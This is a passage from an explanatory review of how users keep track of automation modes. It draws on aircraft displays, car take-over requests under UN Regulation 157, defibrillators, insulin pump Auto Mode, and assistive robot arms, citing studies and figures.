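An accurate mode display can still leave the user a lot to work out. On a Boeing 777, the automatic throttle can be engaged without controlling the aircraft's speed. To find out what is controlling the speed, a pilot has to read the throttle mode, remember whether that mode controls speed, and if it doesn't, read the pitch mode and check that the autopilot is on. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) links this kind of difficulty to a 777 that hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco after its crew had missed or misread several mode changes.

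Their remedy was to put a green border around the speed, altitude or heading figure that the automation was controlling. Pilots look at these figures far more often than at the mode display, so the border puts this information where they already look. The design follows the established principle that information people need to combine should appear together.

Twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience watched a simulated landing approach with and without the borders. They had to call out each mode change, every ten-knot change in speed and every 100-foot change in altitude. With the borders, they called out an average of 4.8 mode changes instead of 3.5, and rated the mental demand at 51 instead of 58 on a 100-point scale.

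In Li and colleagues' study, extra marks on a crowded screen made the task easier, probably because people didn't have to look elsewhere and decode abbreviations. But Li and colleagues warn that a conspicuous border could distract pilots from other information. Their participants also knew that mode changes were coming and had been told to report them. They only had to notice each change, not explain it or predict what the aircraft would do next.

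*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for designing technology that works alongside people, and prediction is central to its advice. The researchers drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after practitioners had used them to evaluate designs. The researchers did not test whether displays that follow the rules reduce mode errors.

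One rule covers modes directly. A display should convey the current mode, how the system works in it, what the system is trying to achieve, and what would make it change to another mode. A companion rule asks for cues that let users predict the system's next actions, since people who can't predict them can only react. The cruise control that jolted Asaf Degani's car on the exit ramp shows how much this would require. While he was driving at 60 mph with his foot on the accelerator, the display would have had to convey the following:

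| What the rule asks for | Degani's cruise control |
|---|---|
| Current mode | On, but overridden |
| How it works in this mode | Leaves the speed to the driver while the accelerator is down |
| Goal | 40 mph |
| What would change the mode | Slowing to 40 mph, or braking |

Four lines of text would be too much for a dashboard, but "Cruise resumes at 40 mph. Brake to cancel." covers nearly all of their content. From "resumes at 40", a driver can tell that the cruise control is on, that it isn't controlling the speed now, and what will change that. The driver can then predict what will happen on the ramp without a mental model of cruise control.

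Degani might still have overlooked the message after ten miles. Jalaeian and colleagues rank interfaces by assertiveness, from displaying information to highlighting it, interrupting the user and finally taking control. They advise designers to use assertive interfaces sparingly, because a misleading interruption can make people perform worse. The cruise control message could therefore stay plain at 60 mph and light up as the car slows towards 40, while the driver can still tap the brake. More urgent alerts raise other problems, because the user may have only seconds to respond.

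A display can't warn drivers about a problem the car hasn't detected, such as a crack in the road that it has mistaken for a lane marking. For such cases, Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that displays help people recognize when the automation's picture of the world is wrong, even if the automation hasn't detected the error. A car could show the lane markings it has detected, so that a driver might notice a line on the dashboard where the road has none. But drivers would have to look away from the road to compare the two, and an untrained driver may not know to do so. Such a display would probably be more useful on a slower machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that shows its map of the room.

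### Controls that show their own state

The control that sets a mode is sometimes the best place to display it. A light switch or a conventional gear lever stays where the user puts it, so its position shows what the user selected. People can see or feel that position without looking at a screen. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues describe similar solutions for robots, in which physical buttons light up to show whether a mode is on.

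Fiat Chrysler gave up this advantage in an electronic gear selector it fitted to the Jeep Grand Cherokee, the Dodge Charger and the Chrysler 300. The driver pushed or pulled the lever to choose a gear, and the lever then sprang back to the centre, so its position was the same in park, reverse, neutral and drive. Letters on the selector and the dashboard showed the gear. If the driver opened the door without selecting park, the car sounded a chime and displayed a warning.

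Some drivers nevertheless got out with the engine running, believing they had selected park, and the car rolled away. By February 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had counted 121 crashes and 30 injuries. In April, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.1 million vehicles worldwide. Inspections of the cars involved had found no equipment failure. The selector had worked as designed, and the drivers had made a mode error.

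These were ordinary drivers using one of the most familiar controls in a car. They probably relied on habits from older cars, in which pushing the lever all the way forward puts the car in park. The crashes show that correct letters on a display, and even a chime, can fail to correct a belief that the driver has no reason to doubt. The crash counts don't measure how often drivers made the mistake, since most who made it presumably noticed and got back in.

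The recall added software that could, in certain circumstances, stop the car from moving if the driver got out without selecting park. This was in effect an indirect mode change. Such changes often cause mode confusion, but this one puts the car in the mode the driver already thinks it is in, so it does no harm if the driver doesn't notice it.

A control that stays where the user puts it can also mislead. If software puts the car in park while an ordinary lever still points to drive, the lever shows what the driver last chose, not what the car is doing. The designer then has to either make the lever move with the mode, as the throttle levers do in a Boeing 737, or use a control that doesn't indicate any mode and make the display much harder to miss. A lever that stays put therefore suits modes that only the user can change.

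### One message, rewritten

Suppose a Level 2 car that requires hands on the wheel shows this message for as long as the system is on:

> Premium Cruise active

An untrained driver can tell from this that something is on. The name suggests a better kind of cruise control, so the driver may not realize that the car is also steering, and nothing in the message rules out reading a text. A more useful version would be:

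> Steering and speed assistance on. Keep your hands on the wheel and watch the road.

The new message describes what the car is doing in ordinary words and uses most of its space for what the driver has to do. It includes "Watch the road" because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. It doesn't mention that braking switches the system off, since the driver doesn't need to know this all the time. When the driver brakes, the car could play a short sound and display "Assistance off because you braked. You are steering." Some of the Gothenburg drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident never worked out what they had done, and this second message would tell them.

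## What helps when the user has only seconds?

The rewritten messages are useful only to someone who has time to read them. An overseer often has to help the automation because something has gone wrong, which is also when the overseer has the most to do. Woods and Patterson (2000) call this the escalation principle in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*. As trouble gets worse or events speed up, people have more to monitor, decide and communicate. An interface that takes effort to use adds to that load, and tends to add the most when people are already busiest.

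In one example, controllers on the ground noticed the hydraulic fluid level dropping several minutes into a space shuttle launch. They quickly calculated that the leak was too slow to require an abort. They then had to inform the flight director, work out how to learn more without endangering the equipment, and change the order in which the crew would shut down the power units. Other controllers and the engineers who had designed the units also wanted information, and a series of meetings followed about the rest of the mission.

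Mission control coped by calling in more experts, including people who had studied the mission beforehand in case they were needed, but a driver has nobody to call. At Level 3, the driver may also have been watching a film and so know little about the traffic when the request to take over arrives.

Woods and Patterson also describe diagnostic programs that explained their conclusions only after reaching them. During a real fault, the explanation arrived while operators were testing their own theories and watching for new problems. They had to stop to compare it with their other displays, so they eventually ignored the programs. Designers can easily miss this kind of failure because serious trouble is rare and users find ways around a clumsy tool. Designers therefore need to test a tool under peak workload, since a low average workload can hide the problem.

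### What an alert can speed up

When a car asks its driver to take over, the driver has to go through several steps, some of which may overlap:

| Step | What the driver has to do | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear, feel or see the request | A sound or vibration |
| Look | Turn from the film or phone to the road | Stopping the film |
| Understand | Work out what is wrong and where the other cars are | A short reason, such as "Lane closed ahead" |
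| Decide | Choose whether to brake, steer or simply keep going | A clear instruction, if the car knows what to do |
| Act | Get hands and feet to the controls and use them | Having nothing in the hands |

An alert mainly helps with the first step. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies. In the few that made the comparison directly, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request. A statistical model using all 129 studies gave sound an advantage of about half a second. Alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster, although they may have helped them respond better.

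The last step depends more on what the driver was doing before the alert. In separate work that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. A louder alarm doesn't shorten the time a driver needs to put down a tablet.

### How long drivers take

The 129 studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average take-over times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Comparisons within individual studies show what made the difference:

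| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |

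The results for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies.

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, which can be sensible. The longest average response time, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment in which the request began a 60-second countdown. Those drivers could have responded faster but had no reason to. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

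Practice matters most for non-experts. In many experiments each person takes over several times, so the average results look better than a first attempt would. An owner may get the first request to take over months after buying the car, with nobody there to explain it. A practice request on a quiet road would probably help, since all three Gothenburg drivers who were unsure of the mode after Level 3 had just had their first request.

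Age had no consistent effect, which is surprising because reactions generally slow with age. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks. But the results are weak evidence about the frailest drivers, because the older groups in the studies that compared ages averaged between 37 and 71 years old. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people over 80.

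Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no agreed take-over time for all situations. One study gave averages of 4.3 seconds for older drivers and 3.6 for younger ones, while another found no significant difference between the age groups. They also report 1,143 take-overs recorded by four manufacturers in real cars, with an average of 1.14 seconds, much faster than in most simulator studies. Ordinary owners may be slower, because the people in the manufacturers' cars were probably trained test drivers who expected trouble.

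### A fast response can be a poor one

Studies often count a take-over as complete when the driver has turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either without understanding what is happening. The 2.72-second average therefore measures only the time to a first response, and a person may need longer to be driving safely.

Urgency makes this first response faster but can make the driving worse. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard. Their analysis covers only how quickly drivers respond, and they warn against using it to decide how much time is safe. Some of the averages also leave out drivers who never responded, the ones a safety engineer most needs to know about.

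The time a car gives its driver before the automation reaches its limit is the *time budget*. Liang and colleagues call what remains after the driver responds the *takeover buffer*:

buffer = time budget − take-over time

If a car warns the driver seven seconds before it reaches its limit, and the driver takes control after three, the buffer is four seconds. If the driver needs eight seconds, the car reaches its limit one second before the driver has control.

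A positive buffer doesn't guarantee a good take-over. Researchers have often used a budget of seven seconds, but the study that popularized it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with budgets of 7, 11 and 15 seconds responded after about 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. The experimenters still recommended 15 seconds. Because response times were similar, any benefit of the longer budget must come from what drivers can do after they respond.

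In the studies the review compared, researchers' recommendations for how much notice to give drivers ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In another study, elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15. But if a request comes very early, drivers who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

### Ten seconds under the UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may do other things but must take over on request.

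The car's request for the driver to take over must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds, the request must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin to stop by itself, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

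Ten seconds is well above the 2.72-second average and more than many researchers recommend, but it leaves less margin for slow drivers. The older group that averaged 4.3 seconds had a standard deviation of 1.84, so a driver three standard deviations slower than average would need almost 10 seconds. A few drivers could need even longer, because take-over times have a long tail of slow responses. However, these drivers were in no hurry and might have been quicker in an emergency.

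Missing the ten-second mark is also less serious than missing the deadline in most experiments, where the driver often faces a collision. Under the regulation, the car brakes gently, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and the driver can still take over during the braking. Stopping from 130 km/h takes at least nine seconds. If the car knows about a limit in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. A driver travelling at 130 km/h then has at least 19 seconds in all to take over.

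The driver may have less than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected problem. The car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem, which may already be close. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

The regulation also requires the car to stop any film or game on its own screens when a take-over request begins, but the car can't stop one on a phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues advise against allowing handheld devices at all if a take-over could be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead.

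The regulation also lets a driver switch the automation off by holding the wheel in response to a request, provided the car detects that the driver is paying attention, which it may do by checking where they are looking. This rule would have changed the outcome for the two Gothenburg drivers who put their hands back on the wheel but didn't press the buttons to take control. It suits what people naturally do, but a driver who thinks they are only being asked to hold the wheel could end up driving without realizing it. The car has to signal that the automation is off, and a sentence such as "You are driving now" would be hard to misread.

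### Defibrillators for people who have never used one

An automated external defibrillator (AED) gives an electric shock to restart a normal heartbeat after some kinds of cardiac arrest. Public buildings keep AEDs for bystanders, who may never have seen one. The user switches it on and follows spoken instructions to stick two pads to the patient's chest. The AED then analyses the heart rhythm to determine whether a shock would help. If so, it tells everyone to stand clear and, on many models, asks the user to press a button.

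In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, Gundry and colleagues (1999) tested how much training people need to use an AED. Fifteen untrained children and 22 emergency medical technicians or paramedics each used one on a mannequin. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. Everyone placed the pads acceptably and kept clear of the mannequin during the shock.

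The 23-second difference is small for children using the device for the first time. The experiment shows that untrained people can follow the instructions. It can't show how people would perform in a real emergency, because a mannequin is much less frightening than a dying relative.

The design of the automated external defibrillator (AED) avoids much of the escalation that Woods and Patterson describe. The AED does the difficult diagnosis and leaves the user a few physical tasks, one at a time. It also switches by itself from analysing to being ready to shock, but the user doesn't have to know the name of either mode because spoken instructions tell them what to do. If the device finds no rhythm that a shock could treat, pressing the shock button does nothing, so a mode error at that point is harmless.

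Spoken instructions alone don't make a device easy to use. *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders* (Andre et al., 2004) compared different models and found that the design affected how well untrained people used them. Even "apply the pads" assumes the user knows to bare the chest and peel off the backing. A first-time user may need a picture on the pads.

A car's request to "take over" leaves far more to the user than an AED's instructions do, because the driver still has to find out what is wrong and choose what to do. Car designers can borrow the AED's plain wording, but they often can't make the request as specific, because a car that could work out exactly what the driver should do could often do it itself.

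### Alarms that people learn to ignore

When hazards are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that one minute of driving in 1,000 contains a real hazard, and that an alarm detects 99% of hazards but also sounds in 1% of ordinary minutes. In 100,000 minutes, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and sounds in 999 of the 99,900 ordinary minutes, so only about one alarm in 11 is real.

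In general, if hazards occur in a share *p* of cases, the alarm detects a share *h* of them, and it sounds in a share *f* of the harmless cases, then

probability that an alarm is real = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A driver who ignores this alarm will be right 10 times out of 11. Telling drivers to take every alarm seriously won't help much, because they have learned from experience that most are false. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of ordinary minutes would make about half the alarms real, giving drivers a much better reason to respond. But if the designer does this by making the alarm less sensitive, it will miss more hazards.

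This loss of response to frequent alerts is called *alert fatigue*, and it also affects people who live with insulin pump alarms or approve an AI agent's actions one by one. Repeated alerts become a problem when they rarely need a response, or when people can't tell which ones do. Repetition alone is not the cause, since drivers in the take-over studies responded one second faster to the second request when the first had required them to act.

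Graded urgency can help by keeping the strongest signals for the cases that need them. Under Regulation 157, a car that can't confirm that the driver is available first gives a distinctive warning. If it still can't confirm this after 15 seconds, it must issue a take-over request, which grows stronger if the driver doesn't respond.

The evidence that a more urgent-sounding alarm speeds people up is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' model, drivers took about 3.4 seconds to respond in low-urgency situations and 2.2 seconds in highly urgent ones, but these figures compare situations, not alarm sounds. Using a harsh sound for minor problems might get quick responses the first few times, but then make the sound less effective when the danger is real.

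Grading a request also doesn't help if the request seems pointless. A driver who gets an early request on a clear road needs a reason to stop watching a film, such as "Motorway ends in 2 km."

### When the machine should not ask

A machine should ask for help only if a slow, first-time user would have time to understand the problem and act, and could do something useful that the machine can't. Otherwise it should go to a safe state by itself and tell the user what it is doing. Designers should estimate the time needed from the slow users they expect, since an average doesn't show whether the slowest will have enough time.

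Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or steer to avoid an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. By contrast, the United Nations rules for Level 2 leave the driver responsible throughout.

Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes while coming to a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. An airliner can't stop in mid-air. With an AED, doing nothing leaves the patient in cardiac arrest, so asking an untrained bystander to help is better than waiting. If the system has no safe state, designers have to make the user's task as small as they can.

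The user may also interrupt a fallback without meaning to. Under Regulation 157, a driver who grips the wheel and looks at the road while the car is stopping can switch the automation off, just as during a take-over request. This suits someone who wants to drive, but a driver who wakes to a braking car may grab the wheel in fright and cancel the stop that was protecting them. A message such as "Stopping safely. Hold the wheel only if you want to drive" could make this less likely if it came before the driver touched the wheel.

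## How do patients and disabled users keep track of devices they depend on?

When an insulin pump's automation reaches a limit, the pump has to keep working, because its user needs insulin day and night. It falls back to simpler rules and leaves more of the work to the patient, who may be asleep or at school.

People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin, called *basal* insulin, and extra doses, called *boluses*, for meals and high blood glucose. The MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, was the first commercial system to adjust basal insulin automatically, using a glucose sensor under the skin. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, the pump aims for a sensor reading of 120 mg/dL when it is in Auto Mode. The patient still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal and finger-prick readings to calibrate the sensor. In Manual Mode, the pump delivers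 basal insulin on a preset schedule.

Pump users get more preparation than most drivers. Medtronic's *MiniMed™ 780G System User Guide*, written for a later model, warns people not to use the system until a healthcare professional has trained them. So users aren't strictly non-experts, but some are as young as seven, and a teacher or babysitter who helps these children may have had no training.

### How a pump leaves automatic mode

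The 670G usually passes through an intermediate state, Safe Basal, on its way from Auto Mode to Manual Mode. In Safe Basal it delivers insulin at a constant rate, based on past deliveries, and ignores the current sensor reading. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists the triggers:

| What triggers Safe Basal | What the patient has to do |
|---|---|
| Pump has delivered its minimum rate for 2½ hours | Enter a finger-prick reading |
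| Pump has delivered its maximum rate for 4 hours | Enter a finger-prick reading |
| Sensor may be reading too low | Enter a finger-prick reading |
| Finger-prick and sensor readings differ by 35% or more | Enter another reading, or calibrate the sensor if prompted |
| No sensor data for more than 5 minutes | Nothing if the signal returns; otherwise respond to the alert |

The home screen shows a shield in Auto Mode, and in Safe Basal the shield has a white outline. The pump sounds an alert when it needs a reading, unless the patient has turned that alert off. If the patient doesn't fix the problem within 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode. Some alarms, such as the one for blocked insulin flow, end Auto Mode without this grace period.

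Medtronic describes Safe Basal as a function within Auto Mode, even though the pump stops responding to the patient's glucose level in Safe Basal. A patient who sees the shield and thinks "Auto Mode is on" therefore has the mode's name right but misunderstands what the pump is doing.

The 670G insulin pump has a feature, separate from Auto Mode, that stops insulin delivery when glucose is low or about to be. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, a patient who wants this protection after the pump switches from Auto Mode to Manual Mode has to turn it on in a settings menu. A patient who notices the switch but doesn't know this may go to sleep believing that the pump will stop delivering insulin if their glucose falls.

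To return to Auto Mode, the patient has to find out which requirements are unmet. Medtronic's *Auto Mode Readiness quick reference* directs them to a status screen, which uses one icon for requirements they have to wait for and another for those they have to act on. Returning could take even longer on the later 770G. According to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*, an alarm that resets that pump also turns Auto Mode off, and the shield disappears. After turning the feature back on, the patient has to wait five hours while the pump warms up.

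### How many patients kept using it?

Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started on the 670G at a clinic. Nearly all got Auto Mode working in the first week. At least 28% had stopped using it by three months, and 33% by twelve. Of the 26 people who had stopped by then, 16 blamed sensor problems, and three stopped because they feared low blood glucose. Lal and colleagues also identify alarms and calibration as a major concern for patients.

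People who spent more time in Auto Mode had better long-term glucose control. This doesn't prove that the automation helped, since people who manage their diabetes carefully may also be better at keeping the pump in Auto Mode. But people who gave up on Auto Mode probably lost something useful in exchange for fewer alerts and only one mode to remember.

Use was higher in a three-month trial with children aged 7 to 13. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* found that they spent a median of 80.6% of the time in Auto Mode, compared with 75.8% for adolescents and 88.0% for adults in earlier research. The researchers thought children did better than adolescents because the trial required their parents to supervise them. Even with that help, the pump left Auto Mode an average of 5.8 times a week.

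Newer pumps leave automatic mode much less often. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of the 670G's successor in adolescents and adults, participants averaged 1.2 exits per week and spent over 94% of the time in automatic mode. Missed calibrations and expired sensors caused many of the exits. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight, or about one disturbed night per person every three weeks.

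A newer sensor then removed the need for routine calibration. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports about 0.1 exits a day with this sensor, both in a follow-up study and among more than 36,000 ordinary users. These groups differ from the children in the earlier trial, so it's unclear from these figures exactly how much the pump improved. But *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a direct comparison in adolescents and young adults that also found fewer alerts with the successor than with the 670G.

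Older people can use these systems. The review *Closed-loop systems* includes a trial of another product, CamAPS FX, in which 37 people aged 60 or over kept the automation running 97% of the time.

These figures show how often pumps left automatic mode. They don't measure mode awareness, such as how long patients took to notice the change or what they believed the pump was doing. When exits are rarer, patients have fewer chances to get confused but also less practice with Manual mode, so someone whose pump switches to it only a few times a year may have forgotten what to do.

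### What the newer pump shows

The 780G calls its automatic mode SmartGuard. When SmartGuard can't adjust insulin to the sensor reading, it delivers a fixed rate for up to four hours instead of 90 minutes. The home screen shows "Exit in" with the time left, and an instruction such as "Enter BG" (blood glucose). This is far better than a white outline, because the patient can see when the pump will leave SmartGuard and how to prevent it.

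The 780G also handles low-glucose protection differently. If the patient was using that feature before SmartGuard started, the pump turns it back on after SmartGuard stops. Restoring the earlier setting leaves the patient with less to remember, which was not the case in the Gothenburg car, and forgetting to turn the protection back on could be dangerous.

The reading used to calculate a bolus still depends on the pump's mode, which is easy to forget. In SmartGuard, the pump can use a sensor reading, but in Manual mode Medtronic tells patients to use a finger-prick reading. A patient who doesn't notice that the pump has left SmartGuard may type in the sensor reading out of habit, which is a mode error. Adding "Use a finger-prick reading for your next dose" to the message that announces the exit could prevent this.

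### Seven movements and a joystick with three

Unlike pump patients, users of assistive robot arms constantly have to change modes themselves, and the device rarely does so on its own. Kinova's JACO arm, which mounts on a wheelchair, has six joints and a gripper, which makes seven movements to control. Its joystick has only three: forward and back, left and right, and a twist. The user therefore switches between modes for moving the hand, turning the wrist and controlling the fingers. A pattern of four small lights shows which mode is active.

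Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a JACO arm at home every day, and all three had difficulty changing modes. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on caregivers. They also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and Kinova employees agreed that forgetting could be "a real nightmare". Kinova was developing a screen to show the mode more clearly, but the researchers point out that this doesn't reduce the number of switches.

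To measure the time spent switching modes, researchers asked six able-bodied people aged 21 to 34 to dial 911, pour water and unscrew a jar with a similar arm. Switching took up 17.4% of their time, including the pauses before and after each switch. On average, each person switched more than 100 times in about half an hour, and they didn't get any faster at it.

The buttons were part of the problem. One button selected hand movement, another selected the wrist, and pressing both together selected the fingers, so anyone who let go of one button slightly early could end up in the wrong mode. Going from wrist to finger mode took 3.2 seconds on average, while leaving finger mode took about one second. The users were young and had full use of their hands. A control that depends on precise timing is likely to cause far more mode errors for someone with weak or shaky hands, however well they understand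 the modes.

### Letting the arm switch for its user

Herlant and colleagues then tested whether software could do the switching. They used a much simpler task, in which people steered a dot around obstacles on a screen. In one mode the keys moved it horizontally, and in the other vertically. The software calculated T(*x*, *m*), the shortest time in which the dot could reach its goal from position *x* if it started in mode *m*. The best mode at each position was

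*m*\*(*x*) = the mode *m* for which T(*x*, *m*) is smallest.

Whenever the dot entered an area with a different best mode, the software switched to that mode. Thirteen able-bodied people tried this without knowing which trials would include automatic switching. The first switch visibly startled many of them, a clear case of automation surprise. All but two soon strongly preferred automatic switching, and one said the software had switched at the moment they would have chosen. The feature didn't make them significantly faster, probably because they were already switching at nearly the best times on their own.

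The experiment shows that people can get used to indirect mode changes that are nearly always right. But the software had the dot's exact destination. With a real robotic arm, it has to predict whether the user is reaching for the cup or the plate beside it. A wrong prediction on the screen means an extra key press, but if the arm is holding a hot drink near the user's face, moving the joystick in the wrong mode could spill it.

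Automatic switching saves effort but makes the mode harder to track. Users can no longer rely on remembering the last button press, so they have to look away from the cup to check the lights.

Later researchers have tried to make the switching more accurate. *LAMS* (2025) proposes using a large language model to choose the mode, partly because the calculation in Herlant's method becomes impractical for an arm with many joints. It also describes a method by Gopinath and colleagues that helps the software infer what the user is reaching for by switching to the mode that will best reveal it. The switch may baffle the user, who may have wanted a different mode.

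Another approach is to suggest mode changes to the user. *In Time and Space* (2023) tested software that suggests combinations of a robot arm's movements to suit the situation. Two versions, which differed in when they made suggestions, both reduced mode switches, completion time and perceived workload compared with ordinary control. If users have to accept a suggestion before it takes effect, they always know that the mode has changed, and they still feel in control. That feeling matters because, in research the paper cites, people felt less in control of a robot in its autonomous mode and less stressed after switching to manual.

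Designers can also choose better modes. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the user points a robot arm's gripper with a sweeping motion and then moves it in that direction. People used this system, ordinary mode switching and a machine-learning method for three tasks. *Point and Go* cut mode switches by 33%, pauses by 41% and completion times by 31%. Pushing the joystick forward can move the arm in different directions at different times, but the user can see which direction because the gripper is pointing that way. The designers of the Rolland wheelchair had a similar aim for its joystick.

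### Signals for people who see, hear and read differently

To use the robot arm's lights or the pump's white outline, a person has to see them and remember what they mean. Diabetes can damage eyesight, so a thin outline is a poor choice for a pump even if the patient isn't colour-blind. Much of the 780G's display doesn't depend on colour alone. On its graph, for example, finger-prick readings are red drops and meals are yellow knives and forks, so a person who can't distinguish the colours can still tell the symbols apart by shape.

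Sound has limits too. A blind patient needs help to confirm a dose given with the 780G's one-button bolus feature, even though patients set the dose by counting beeps or vibrations. Medtronic warns patients never to rely on these signals alone, in case the speaker or vibrator fails, and to confirm the dose on the screen.

The same feature works only in the pump's sleep mode, which starts two minutes after the screen goes dark. During those two minutes the pump looks asleep but doesn't respond to the button. This design fails Andre and Degani's test because the two states look identical but the same press has different results. The beep or vibration after a successful press reveals the difference, but only to someone who can hear or feel it.

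Reading can also be an obstacle. Medtronic instructs patients to respond to an alarm on the 670G by reading the first screen, pressing a button to see the rest of the message, and then following the directions. Patients who read slowly or know little English may never get to the part about what to do. Putting the action first, in a few large words, would help them and probably everyone else.

Using two channels at once makes a signal harder to miss. If a patient notices a message on the screen with probability *v* and a sound with probability *a*, and the two are independent, then

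probability of missing both = (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*).

Suppose a patient notices the pump's screen 50% of the time and its sound 80% of the time. If the two are independent, the patient has a 10% chance of missing an alert that uses both, compared with 20% for the sound alone. A deaf patient would miss the same alert 50% of the time, so the pump also needs to vibrate. A thick duvet can muffle the sound and the vibration together, so those two aren't always independent, and the second can add less than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

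Experiments also show that people respond faster to combined signals. In *Audiovisual integration of the dynamic hand-held tool at different stimulus intensities*, younger and older adults responded to faint signals in these average times:

| Signal | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 521 ms | 655 ms |
| Sound only | 584 ms | 673 ms |
| Both | 502 ms | 575 ms |

With both signals, the older group was about as fast as the younger group was with sound alone. Adding the second signal helped the older adults more than the younger ones here, but with stronger signals it helped the younger adults more, so designers can't count on it to close the age gap in response speed. Combined signals also produced the fastest responses in *Effect of aging on audiovisual integration*, which used speech, and in *Exogenous Bimodal Cues Attenuate Age-Related Audiovisual Integration*.

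In all three experiments, people responded faster to visual signals than to sounds, whereas drivers in the take-over studies responded faster to sounds. This is probably because people in a laboratory are watching for the signal, while a driver may be watching a film. A patient with a pump under their clothes is more like the driver, since they usually aren't looking at the pump.

The differences in speed are small. In *Age-related changes to the attentional modulation of temporal binding*, older adults took about a quarter of a second longer than younger ones to respond to a visual signal. A car at 130 km/h travels nine metres in that time, but the delay makes no practical difference with a pump that allows 90 minutes for a response. Whether the patient notices the pump's alert at all matters more, and these experiments can't show whether a sleeping person or someone with severe hearing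 loss would notice it.

A second signal can also distract people if it doesn't mean the same thing as the first. In the driving simulator experiment *Effects of Visual and Acoustic Distraction on Driving Behavior and EEG*, people had to brake when a brake light came on together with an additional signal. Older drivers braked more slowly when the additional signal was visual than when it was a sound. *Effects of Aging in Multisensory Integration*, a systematic review, found that visual and tactile distractions seemed to affect older adults more. A sound and a message should therefore announce the same change, and the screen should show no decorative animation while they do.

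Newer pumps show much of their information on a phone. According to MiniMed's technical guide to its Flex pump, patients monitor and control the pump mainly through a phone app. A larger screen should help people who struggle with small text, but the phone has its own modes, such as "Do not disturb". During setup, the app asks for permission to sound alerts even in that mode. Patients can also see their data on a watch, which may lag slightly behind the app.

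Manufacturers deal with some differences in ability by excluding people. The 780G and Flex guides advise against pump therapy for anyone whose cognitive or physical impairment prevents them from operating the pump safely. That is reasonable for a device that can deliver a fatal dose. But a patient's eyesight or memory may decline years after they start using the pump, and a display they could only just manage at first will eventually become too hard to use.

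### When the interface adapts to its user

An interface that adjusts to its user could help with such changes. It might enlarge the text for someone who keeps leaning towards the screen, or repeat an alert in a different form if the user doesn't respond to the first. Adjustments like these are fairly safe because they don't change what any control does.

The risk is greater when the system changes what a control does. Herlant and colleagues suggest a button that would move a robot arm to the mode its user most likely wants next. This would save presses, but the same button would lead to different modes depending on the arm's prediction. That prediction would be a hidden mode unless the arm showed the next mode before the user pressed the button.

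People also adapt to the system. In the automatic-switching experiment, they learned where the software would help and seemed to change their routes to get more help. If the software later learned a new rule, their habits would no longer fit, and no change on the screen would warn them. A caregiver who picks up the joystick would face the same problem, because the software would have adapted to somebody else.

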